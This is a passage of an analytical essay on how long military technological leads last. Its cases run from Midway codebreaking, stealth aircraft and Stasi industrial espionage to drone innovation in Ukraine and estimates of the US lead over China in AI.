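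The lead was very short. Japan had planned to change the code that spring but postponed it until the last days of May, and the change then cut off most of the Americans' access for a time. If Japan had kept to its schedule, Nimitz might not have known where to send his carriers. Choosing between using a secret and protecting it is also easier when a single battle is at stake, because one large success could be worth more than reading messages for months longer.

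Midway ended Japan's advance in the central Pacific and may have saved the Americans a year or more of fighting. It did not decide who won the war, since the United States was already building more than a dozen large carriers and Japan could not match that.

### Silence after the war

Three days after the battle, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known the Japanese plan in advance. The government considered prosecuting the newspaper but dropped the case, partly because a trial would have drawn attention to the secret. Japan seems not to have noticed the story.

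Britain and the United States kept their success against Enigma secret until the 1970s. Other countries still used similar rotor machines, and governments that trusted these machines were less likely to replace them. In 1970 a former German intelligence officer still maintained in public that nobody had broken the U-boat ciphers. Dönitz had often suspected during the war that they had been broken, but the Allies' silence afterwards more or less reassured him. When he learned the truth, he told historians that they would have to start again from the beginning.

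Secrecy also distorted what Allied experts learned from the war. The American analysts who measured how well U-boats could find convoys did not know that German codebreakers had guided some of the boats. The 1953 report corrected their estimate so that the navy could plan against future submarines. Without decrypts, a U-boat in late 1942 could effectively search about 2,450 square miles a day for a convoy. The apparent figure averaged 4,450 when Dönitz chose a target from decrypts.

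## Comparisons across many cases and countries

Close study of one campaign can show what a lead achieved, but explaining why some leads last months and others decades requires comparing several. Brow compared British early-warning radar, the American atomic bomb and American stealth aircraft.

### Three leads, four explanations

Brow examined each case for four possible causes of a long lead: political context, capacity, secrecy and integration. Political context means the number of great powers and the relations among them. Capacity means science, industry and resources, and Brow measured it with an index based on a state's share of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, energy use, population and city-dwellers.

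| Lead | Length, by Brow's dates | Great powers at the time | Secrecy | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British radar | About nine months in 1940 | Several | Germany missed the purpose of the towers | A complete air-defence system |
| American atomic bomb | Four years, 1945–49 | Two | Soviet spies inside the project | Less important, in Brow's view |
| American stealth | Mid-1980s to 2002 | Two, then one | Government denied the programme until 1988 | Combined with guided bombs |

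A stealth aircraft sends very little of a radar's energy back to the receiver. Most designers in the early 1970s thought this was not worth attempting, because detection range depends only on the fourth root of the radar cross-section, a measure of how large an aircraft looks to a radar:

*detection range is proportional to (radar cross-section)^¼*

Halving a bomber's radar cross-section shortens its detection range by only about a sixth. But a thousandfold cut would reduce a range of 200 kilometres to about 36.

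In 1974 engineers at Skunk Works, the secret design office of the American company Lockheed, worked out how to make aircraft hard to detect by radar, using flat panels angled to reflect the waves away. They relied partly on a theory that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published in an open scientific journal in 1962, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The Soviet Union had the theory first, but chose to spend its money on air defences.

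The United States used the F-117 stealth aircraft against Iraq in 1991. It flew 2 per cent of the attack sorties but hit nearly 40 per cent of the strategic targets, such as command centres. Brow attributes much of this to precision-guided bombs, without which even an undetected aircraft would have missed most of its targets.

Brow ends the stealth lead in 2002, when an American think tank published its first papers on "anti-access" strategies, in which China and Russia use layers of missiles and sensors to keep American forces at a distance. This date is weak, because a paper about a countermeasure does not show that the countermeasure works. Brow reasonably discounts an earlier date, March 1999, when a Serbian missile brought down an F-117, because the aircraft had been flying the same routes for days. If the lead ended when China put its own stealth fighter into service in 2017, it lasted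 about 33 years instead of 18. If only bombers count, the lead was still running in 2025, when China had not fielded a single stealth bomber, according to Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025).

### Testing Brow's ranking

Brow ranks integration as probably the most important cause of an advantage, followed by an unstable political setting. Capacity ranks lower because any state that competes at all must have it, and secrecy ranks lower because, in Brow's view, it adds only a little time.

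The atomic case fits Brow's account badly. Brow explains that both superpowers built nuclear weapons so thoroughly into their strategies that neither could get ahead. That describes the later Cold War, not the American monopoly, when the United States had few bombs and hardly anyone who could assemble them. The American lead nevertheless lasted more than five times as long as Britain's lead in radar, which was the best integrated of the three technologies. Integration explains why Britain gained so much from a lead of a few months, but not how long a lead lasts, which was the question Brow set out to answer.

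The political explanation is impossible to test with these cases. Brow treats the Cold War as stable, and treats both 1930s Europe, which had several great powers, and the world after 1991, which had one, as unstable. Each lead therefore occurred under a different political system, and with three cases and four causes, almost any ranking could be made to fit. The stealth lead may also have lasted so long more because opponents were weak than because of the technology.

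Capacity may rank low only because the index measures it poorly. In the 1980s the index put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States, with 16 to 17 per cent of the world total against 12 to 13, shortly before the Soviet collapse. An index of steel and people does not measure whether a country can make good computers or precise machine tools, which stealth required.

Secrecy should probably rank higher. Alan Brown, one of the F-117's designers, said that the secrecy was partly meant to hide that anyone had solved the problem of stealth. Foreign engineers who thought stealth was hopeless had no reason to work on it, so this secrecy may have added years to the US lead. It could not protect the atomic bomb in the same way after Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked. The study's answer to how long a lead lasts is "it depends", which Brow admits is "wholly unsatisfying".

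### Who copies, and how fast

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which Brow borrows, makes more definite predictions. An innovation that requires little money and little reorganisation will soon spread to most states that want it, while the leader will keep its advantage longest when an innovation requires a great deal of both, because few states will manage to adopt it. Horowitz's example of the latter is the aircraft carrier, since a navy has to pay for the ships and learn an entirely different way of fighting.

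Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive but require less reorganisation, because a government can keep them outside its normal command structure, as the Soviet Union did. Under the theory, rich or determined great powers should therefore copy them fairly quickly. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for established organisations to adopt, so new groups with fewer habits to change have an advantage. States that cannot afford an innovation may look for a countermeasure or a powerful ally instead.

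The theory is difficult to test because organisational change is much harder to measure than money. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, challenged the theory's account of suicide bombing partly by looking at the size of the groups that adopted the tactic. Horowitz replied that size was the wrong test because the theory does not link group size to suicide bombing. The argument continued on the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF. The theory is hard to refute if its supporters and critics cannot agree on what would count as adoption capacity.

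HMS *Dreadnought* shows how the theory works in an easier case. Britain commissioned the battleship in December 1906. Older battleships carried a few heavy guns and many lighter ones. *Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns, which gave it the firepower of two or three older ships, and steam turbines that made it faster. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Britain gave up some of its advantage in numbers to get a lead in quality.

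A dreadnought was very expensive, but a navy that already had battleships, dockyards and trained gunners could use one without fundamentally reorganising. The theory therefore predicts that rich naval powers would copy it quickly and poorer ones would stop competing or buy from abroad. Germany commissioned its first dreadnought in October 1909, less than three years after the original. Japan's fleet was mostly British-built in 1905, but by 1913 Japan had two new capital ships faster and heavier than their British counterparts, according to Gilli and Gilli.

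Germany managed this in spite of its admiralty. The head of the navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, feared that bigger ships would cost him support in parliament. The navy had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905, and Tirpitz had obstructed German research on turbines. Once he changed his policy, German industry supplied most of what the navy needed. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour about as strong as eight inches of British armour, and by 1911 German firms were making good turbines without foreign help. The navy checked its new rangefinder by buying the best British one and comparing the two.

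Britain was at peace throughout its lead, so the new ship won no battles in that time. The British and German fleets met at Jutland in 1916, ten years after *Dreadnought*. Gilli and Gilli report that 2.45 per cent of British heavy shells and 2.3 per cent of German ones hit. German technology had caught up, but Britain had many more ships. The National Interest's *China Wants To Have The World's Best Navy (Will It Succeed?)* counts 19 German dreadnoughts and seven battlecruisers added between 1908 and 1917, a very large effort that still left Germany well behind. After Jutland, Germany relied increasingly on submarines, which fits Horowitz's prediction that a state unable to match a rival will look for another way to fight.

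### Why a fighter may be harder to copy than a battleship

Gilli and Gilli argue that cases like *Dreadnought* are a misleading guide to modern competition because weapons have become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 stealth fighter 1.7 million and the newer F-35 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

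This makes copying harder. The imitator needs what economists call absorptive capacity: the laboratories, test sites, machine tools and experienced staff to use someone else's knowledge. In the First World War, a car maker could switch to aircraft engines within a year because both industries used similar tools and skills. A modern car factory is little help in building a stealth fighter, which can lose its protection against radar if three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

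The knowledge is also harder to steal because much of it is tacit, learned through experience and impossible to write down fully. The United States lost the ability to make a material code-named Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all of the staff who knew the process had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so no defector could take all the knowledge behind it.

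Soviet submarine propellers illustrate both the argument and its limits. An American spy ring run by John Walker told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but this information was of little use by itself because Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Knowing what it lacked, the Soviet Union bought better machines in the early 1980s from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls.

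Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing Germany's copying of *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22. China had nearly every advantage. Its economy grew by about 3,000 per cent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 per cent between 1890 and 1916. China could also buy far more foreign technology and examine the F-117 that crashed in Serbia, and it stole files through computer espionage on an enormous scale. But Germany needed only three to five years to copy *Dreadnought*, whereas Gilli and Gilli judged that China's stealth fighter, the J-20, was still inferior to the F-22 twenty years after work on it began.

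The German and Chinese cases differ in the evidence available and in how far behind each country started. Historians can compare British and German equipment by how it performed in battle at Jutland, but no J-20 has ever fought an F-22, and the details needed to compare them are secret. Germany also started closer to the leading technology of its time, since Krupp was already among the world's best steelmakers. When China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, it could build only old Soviet designs on its own.

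Horowitz had earlier written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and that reorganising an armed force to use them is harder. Gilli and Gilli argue that the main obstacle is engineering, which comes before reorganisation. Horowitz and another critic, Shahryar Pasandideh, challenged them in the same journal later in 2019, in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues 2019). The disagreement matters for judging a lead because, on Horowitz's view, a rival may have an equivalent weapon long before it can use it well, whereas Gilli and Gilli's view implies that building the weapon may itself take decades.

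China's later progress counts against the stronger form of the complexity argument. Cliff (2021) calculates in *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* that the J-10 fighter entered service 27 years after the comparable American F-16, but the J-20 followed the F-22 by only 12 years. The delay fell by more than half even though the aircraft became far more complex. CAPSS (2025), an Indian think tank, says observers have underestimated China's ability to produce new designs and expects China to be the first to put the next generation of fighters into service.

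The two findings are compatible if China's absorptive capacity grew faster than the complexity of the aircraft. In that case, complexity delays a rival starting from a low base but protects the leader much less once the rival has built its own industry. Twelve years is still much longer than the Soviet Union took to copy the Nene engine, which it had in quantity production within three years of the sale.

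### Twenty years of East German theft

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) covers almost everything that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, collected on foreign science and technology between 1968 and 1989, whereas case histories of espionage usually concern one famous secret. The Stasi logged each item in a database that survived the fall of the regime only by luck. Glitz and Meyersson counted 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. About 100,000 of these items concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

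Stasi staff had labelled each item with keywords, which the economists used to match items to 16 industries. They then asked whether industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Put simply, they estimated:

*change in the productivity gap over three years = b × (items received in the previous three years ÷ industry's output) + other influences*

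The other influences included patents, the initial size of the gap, and anything constant about an industry or common to a period. The estimate of *b* was −0.049, so the gap narrowed more, or widened less, where more information had arrived.

The Stasi might have sent spies to industries that were going to change anyway, so the economists looked for unplanned changes in the flow of information. Informants sometimes stopped reporting, probably often because they had retired or lost their jobs. When the economists used only these interruptions, the estimated effect more than doubled, although the difference could have been due to chance. They also checked whether the stolen information predicted how other countries' productivity changed relative to West Germany's. It generally did not, as one would expect if only East Germany benefited.

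In the final version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without East Germany's industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. In an earlier version, from 2017, East German industry was about 35 per cent as productive as West German industry in 1989, so a reduction of that size would have left it at about 30 per cent. The effect estimated in the 2017 version was about half as large, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

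Theft on this scale slowed the growth of West Germany's lead but did not end it, because West German technology kept advancing. In electronics, the Stasi's main target, West German productivity was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. By the 2017 estimates, it would have been about 6.6 times in 1989 without espionage.

Stolen information also helped most where East Germany was already close to the West. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, the estimated effect was about twelve times as large as in the quarter with the largest gap, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. This supports Gilli and Gilli's point about absorptive capacity with much broader evidence than the two weapons they studied, although the industries were civilian and the technology was mostly simpler than a stealth fighter.

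Espionage seems to have hurt East Germany's own research, as industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Meyersson told the magazine *Science*, in an article that OODA Loop quotes, that espionage was "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". The historian Kristie Macrakis calls East Germany's whole computing effort a fiasco. In one of her examples, the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi in November 1986 for documents and samples relating to the one-megabit memory chip, and agents delivered material in May, June and September 1988. The request took at least 18 months to produce much, in an industry where chips became outdated in a few years.

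Patents are a doubtful measure of research in a planned economy, however. *Innovation Under Central Planning* (Frieling, 2021) found no significant link between patents and later productivity growth in East German industries from 1950 to 1989. East Germany may therefore have lost less useful research than the fall in patents suggests. The Soviet Union also depended on Western technology, and in 1985 the CIA thought it unlikely to end that dependence without falling further behind.

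### Does a bigger arsenal win crises?

The American nuclear monopoly won few concessions from Stalin. In 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether nuclear superiority helps in general.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which nuclear-armed states confronted each other. Some involved several states, so he divided them into pairs and recorded each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. States with more nuclear weapons than their opponent were more likely to achieve their aims. Kroenig argues that a crisis is a contest in taking risks, and that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to take more risk.

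Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied a different sample of more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001, each intended to make another state give something up or change what it was doing. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking territory, and that using one to punish a refusal would harm the attacker's own interests so much that the threat is hard to believe.

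The studies partly answer different questions. Kroenig asks whether having the larger arsenal helps a state when both sides have the bomb, while Sechser and Fuhrmann ask mainly whether having the bomb makes a demand more effective. A larger arsenal might help a state stand firm in a crisis without helping it extract concessions.

Each sample also has a serious weakness. Kroenig's 52 observations include both sides of each crisis, and one side's success usually means the other's failure, so they contain much less information than 52 independent crises would. A few debatable judgements about who won could therefore change the result. For example, Kroenig counts the Cuban missile crisis as an American victory, despite Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

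Sechser and Fuhrmann have more cases but can observe only threats that governments made. If a weaker state gives way before its nuclear-armed rival says anything, the success never enters the data. Nuclear states might also save explicit threats for their most difficult disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for this kind of selection and found the same result, but any such adjustment depends on assumptions about the threats governments didn't make.

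Neither study provides much evidence about a short monopoly. Kroenig's sample covers only cases in which both sides had the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann's sample includes the monopoly years, but they are only four of the 84 it covers. Still, the two studies make it hard to claim that a nuclear lead automatically brings political gains, because even Kroenig finds only that superiority improves the odds.

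### Leads that left no record

Studies that compare several cases are still biased towards famous ones. Brow's three technologies all worked and all gave their owner some advantage. Horowitz studied innovations that had already become important. Gilli and Gilli chose two of the most admired weapons of their time, so their study shows how long it takes to copy an outstanding success but not how often a new weapon becomes one.

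The East German database gives some idea of how much this can matter, because the Stasi recorded useless material along with the rest. Its staff graded some of the items and rated only 2.8 per cent of those "very valuable". The 2017 estimates suggest that a "very valuable" item did roughly 70 times as much to narrow the productivity gap as the average item. The grades are imperfect, since items with a low grade also appeared to help while those graded "valuable" did not. Still, anyone who knew only about the celebrated thefts would greatly overestimate the value of a typical one.

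No comparable register exists for technological leads. To find out how often a short lead changes a campaign, researchers would need to start with a list drawn up in advance, such as one of every weapon a defence ministry was developing in a given year, and trace what happened to each item. Most entries would probably be dull, and many of the files would be secret or lost.

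## Drones in Ukraine: leads observed in a current war

Unlike historians of past wars, analysts of the war in Ukraine don't know how it will end when they choose which weapons to write about, so they also record devices that came to nothing. In September 2024, for example, Ukrainian media reported that a Russian attack drone had come down with a Starlink satellite terminal on board. Russia never adopted the idea, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. But much of the evidence comes from the two armies, and both have reasons to exaggerate.

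Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. For years, drones have caused 75 to 85 per cent of casualties near the front line, according to Horowitz and two colleagues in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026).

### Fibre-optic drones

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft, often carrying explosives, that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. It costs about $500 to make, not counting labour (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, 2025). The video and the pilot's commands normally travel by radio, so an enemy can break the connection by transmitting noise on the same frequencies.

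A fibre-optic drone trails a cable thinner than fishing line back to its pilot. Radio jamming has no effect on it. It also emits no radio signal that could reveal where the drone or the pilot is, as an analyst explained in RUSI's *Ukraine war* (2024). But the cable limits its range and can catch on trees and pylons.

Russia began using fibre-optic drones in the spring of 2024, according to CEPA's *A new and more deadly drone on Russia's battlefields*, and at first Ukraine saw no need for them. That August, Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and jammed the ordinary Russian drones there. Russia responded with fibre-optic ones, as SOFX's *Russia Deploying Fiber-Optic Drones In Kursk* (2024) reported on 20 August, two weeks into the invasion.

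Ukrainian troops in Kursk depended on a single supply route, from Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) describes how Russian drone pilots hit supply trucks, personnel carriers and American-made tanks. A Ukrainian medic recalled that drones watched every route and left no way to bring in ammunition or food. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025, after seven months.

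Sutea reports that Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, an unprecedented ratio. A disproportionate share of the videos of fibre-optic drone strikes that Russian war bloggers published came from Kursk. Bloggers are more likely to post hits than misses, so the videos are better evidence of where Russia concentrated these drones than of how well they worked. Russia also attacked with large numbers of infantry and with North Korean troops. The drones were probably one of the main reasons the Ukrainians could not stay in Kursk, but a force supplied by one road was vulnerable anyway.

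Ukraine was still racing to catch up in June 2025, according to Farrell's *Warfare in Ukraine has changed… again*. Production then rose quickly, and within months Ukraine had approved more than 80 domestic designs. One Ukrainian unit now flies a model with a range of about 40 kilometres.

If Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones ran from the spring of 2024 to the middle of 2025, it lasted a little over a year. Russia had useful numbers of them by August 2024, so the lead was usable for about ten months. Ukrainian firms must have had prototypes before production took off, so the lead would be shorter if it were counted only until the first prototypes. Russia seems to have stayed ahead in numbers for longer, though. In February 2026, The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026) still described Ukraine as scrambling to catch up. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September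 fibre-optic models made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard was using, up from about a fifth.

Neither side has found a counter to fibre-optic drones as good as jamming was against radio-controlled ones. Soldiers fire shotguns at them, hang nets along supply roads, and use radar or microphones for some warning. Chapple reported in *Smart Barbed Wire* that a Ukrainian developer said in autumn 2026 that troops were using its fence-like barrier, which snags and cuts the drones' cables. It is unclear how many drones the barrier has stopped.

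Software offers another way around jamming, because a drone that can guide itself to a target needs no link to a pilot. Russian jamming had not kept pace with Ukrainian drones of this kind by mid-2026, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute.

### Interceptors and jet drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed drone. The basic model has a propeller and carries its warhead hundreds of miles to a fixed target. Interceptor missiles can cost millions of dollars each, more than ten times as much as the drone, according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). Ukraine therefore built interceptor drones, cheap aircraft that destroy other drones in flight, and was using them successfully by 2025.

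Russia soon began flying its drones higher, repainting them to make them harder to spot, and fitting sensors that detect an interceptor so the drone can dodge. The Lowy Institute's *Dispatch Ukraine adaptation battle intensifies* says that Russia's larger industry then spread these changes quickly. Ukraine's overall interception rate still rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May and that Russian launches then fell noticeably.

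Russia next responded with large numbers of jet-powered drones. The newest models fly at around 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, at least twice as fast as the propeller version. Katola (2026) reported in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that this can cut the reaction time of Ukrainian gun crews from about a minute to six seconds.

Ukraine had plenty of warning, because an Iranian-made jet version appeared over the country in January 2024 and the new Russian types did not arrive until 2026. According to CSIS, the first Russian model kept the old airframe, which was too weak to manoeuvre at jet speeds, so Russia had to redesign the aircraft and change its production lines. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to prepare for the new types.

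The table shows how launches grew. The June and July figures come from Harasym and colleagues, and the August figure comes from UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold*. The summer interception rate comes from Muchitsch (2026), *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, and the November figures come from Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. The weekly numbers, except for the 255 in the last row, are calculated from these figures.

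| Period (2026) | Jet drones launched per week | Share stopped | Not stopped per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | about 80 | 50–60% | 30–40 |
| July | about 340 | 50–60% | 135–170 |
| August | about 630 | 50–60% | 250–315 |
| One week in late November | about 1,130 | 77% | 255 |

Ukraine's defences improved a great deal between August and late November, but Russia launched so many more jet drones that about as many still got through. A single week may not be typical. The rates also come from Ukraine's armed forces and don't always measure the same thing. For instance, the 84 per cent in NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) covers only one raid and includes drones that jamming brought down.

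Culverwell (2026) reported in *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* that by late August Ukraine had tested four types of interceptor against the jets, and that its defence minister wanted to make thousands. A new model had made its first kills by 22 September. If Russia had useful numbers of jets in July, its advantage lasted two or three months if measured to those first kills, or four to five if measured to the better results of November. Even then the interceptors were only a partial counter. Ukraine's ordinary interceptors had given it an advantage for a similar period, from their expansion in early spring until the jets arrived in large numbers.

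### Estimates of how long an advantage lasts

The most precise published estimates come from The Strategist, an Australian policy website. It reports that a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months in 2022 before something replaced it, five or six months in 2023, three to four in 2024, and barely four to six weeks by early 2025. These estimates are also the hardest to check, because The Strategist gives no source for them and does not explain what counts as a new technology.

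Matlack and colleagues say that the cycle from problem to solution to enemy response often takes weeks. They interviewed 12 soldiers, volunteers, officials and others in Kyiv in 2024, but they cite other analysts for this claim. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister, cites a writer named Kirichenko when he writes that the time before an effective counter appears has "sometimes" shrunk to weeks (Honcharuk (2026), in *Time Domain*). Matlack and colleagues also cite Kirichenko, on how quickly drones become obsolete, so the two estimates may not be fully independent. Honcharuk chairs a drone company, which benefits if armies believe they must keep buying new models.

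CSIS's evidence includes parts from crashed Gerans. A Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025 contained a satellite receiver installed only a week earlier. This shows how fast Russia can deliver a new part, but not how long the part remains useful.

Russia changed the antennas on its Geran drones roughly every two to six months during 2025. Ukraine jams the satellite signals that the drones use to navigate. An antenna with several elements can detect which direction the jamming is coming from and cancel it. Each element beyond the first lets it resist one more jammer, so a four-element antenna can resist three. Gerans carried an improved eight-element antenna by January 2025, a 16-element one by March and a different 16-element layout by June. Some had a third 16-element design by the end of the year.

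Fibre-optic drones gave Russia a usable lead for about ten months, and the jet and interceptor leads lasted a few months each. These periods are much longer than the estimated four to six weeks and closer to the five months that McCue measured between upsets in the Bay of Biscay. The shorter estimates are probably right for small modifications, such as a new antenna layout or a change in tactics. A new kind of drone takes longer to counter because the enemy has to organise production and train people.

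### Copying and mass production

Drones are easy to copy, partly because they land in enemy territory. Ukrainian forces recovered a wrecked Shahed on 13 September 2022, about a month after Russia received its first shipment. Even the United States copied a captured Shahed to make its own attack drone, according to Honcharuk.

Many of the parts are also ordinary commercial goods. CSIS found that Russia first added a mobile-phone modem to a Geran by taping it to the tail in a 3D-printed box, with a power bank. The later standard version used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. Reels of optical fibre are for sale on AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site.

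Small workshops can do much of the rest. A Ukrainian instructor told Matlack and colleagues that building an FPV drone was "basically advanced Lego". Soldering one takes up to 45 minutes, and volunteers share problems in group chats. Garages are slower than large factories but make worse targets for Russian missiles. FPV drones have almost none of the complexity that Gilli and Gilli say protects a stealth fighter from imitation.

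But an army needs drones in large numbers. One Ukrainian soldier said his unit alone needed hundreds of FPV drones a week. Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's government committee on AI, told The Strategist that innovation was "not the decisive factor" and that the real competition was in producing more. Ukraine's many small suppliers invented quickly but left the army with incompatible systems. One volunteer group waited nine months for officials to certify its mobile repair workshop, although the group had written the certification criteria itself.

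Access to materials can also keep one side ahead. Ukraine and Russia both depend on Chinese fibre, but The Moscow Times cites a Bloomberg report that China had stopped exporting drones to Ukraine while continuing to supply Russia. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company now sells reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia. Ukraine has been making more of its own parts, and by 2025 about 38 per cent of its drones relied on Chinese components, down from nearly all in the first year of the war.

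Training has a similar effect. *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that Russia gathered skilled pilots in an elite unit called Rubicon, whose fibre-optic drones struck deep behind the front and made Ukrainian brigades rethink their supply routes. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in 2025 that the country needed more interceptor crews as well as better equipment. This fits the organisational half of Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, since almost any army can afford FPV drones but some cannot reorganise around them.

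Skill might partly make up for numbers, but the evidence is thin. The Moscow Times quotes a claim that Ukrainian fibre-optic drones hit their targets 80 per cent of the time and Russian ones only 25 per cent. If that were true, Russia would need more than three drones for every Ukrainian one to hit as many targets. The figures favour Ukraine so heavily that they need independent confirmation.

### Effects on the war

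Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, although most of the senior officers Honcharuk knew had opposed the idea. According to Honcharuk's *Winning Time* (2026), this branch has about 2.5 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel and accounts for roughly a third of Russian losses. If that is right, the drone units are very effective for their size. But pilots have an incentive to overclaim, because kills earn points that their units can use to order weapons. Infantry and artillery also make many targets easier to destroy by holding them in place first.

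Honcharuk argued in May 2026 that a unit that updates its methods every six weeks outperforms one that updates them once a year, even with fewer people and resources. By November he had conceded that a slower army can compensate with mass, as Russia does.

The direction of the war has changed more than once. Russian forces gained ground through 2025, when their drones were partly cutting Ukrainian supply routes, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction*. In February 2026 Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days, and Horowitz and colleagues give much of the credit to its expanded drone operations. Russia's jet drones did great damage to Ukrainian cities later that year, but by September they had won Russia neither territory nor a surrender, according to Smart and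 Pfarrer's *Russia's New Jet Drones Are Four Times Harder to Stop* (2026).

No single device has ended the war. CNAS, another Washington think tank, explained in an earlier report that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each kept copying the other and because commercial technology spreads quickly. Fibre-optic drones in Kursk come closest to deciding a campaign. Drones still mattered to the war as a whole. Ukraine turned to them partly because it was short of artillery shells, and without them it might have lost far more territory.

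## How far the evidence carries over to AI

The American lead over China in AI is about as long as the leads in the drone war in Ukraine. But AI models, unlike drones, already do part of the work of building their successors. If this speeds up development enough, a lead of a few months could grow instead of disappearing.

### How large the gap is

In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, estimated that the United States was about six months ahead in AI. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs an American think tank on technological competition, spoke at the same event and called the race increasingly "neck and neck" (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). The next month, the writer Dan Wang put the leading American companies six to nine months ahead (Freedom Frequency, *America and China*).

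Evaluators get similar figures by testing models. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American ones. It treated the models as students and the test questions as an exam, in which the chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

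CAISI used the test results of 35 models to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty, then compared when American and Chinese models had reached the same ability. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI belongs to one of the two rival countries, but its estimate of the gap is more believable because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some it had kept private.

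The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on many of the tests that Moonshot published. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter article, put Kimi K3 about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. This backward-looking gap is the time since American models were as good as Kimi K3. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model. A lead in radar or the atomic bomb corresponds to the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure until it has closed. The article forecast that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, between December 2026 and March 2027, a lead of roughly 9 to 11 months.

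| Source | What it compared | Chinese lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | about 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | about 8 |
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | Kimi K3, an index weighted towards agents and coding | 1.2–1.6 |

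The smallest reported gaps between AI models come from tests that developers choose themselves or can easily target. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart in performance (as reported by Caixin Global, 2026). That could still be a lead of months, because a few points near the top of a test can take months to gain.

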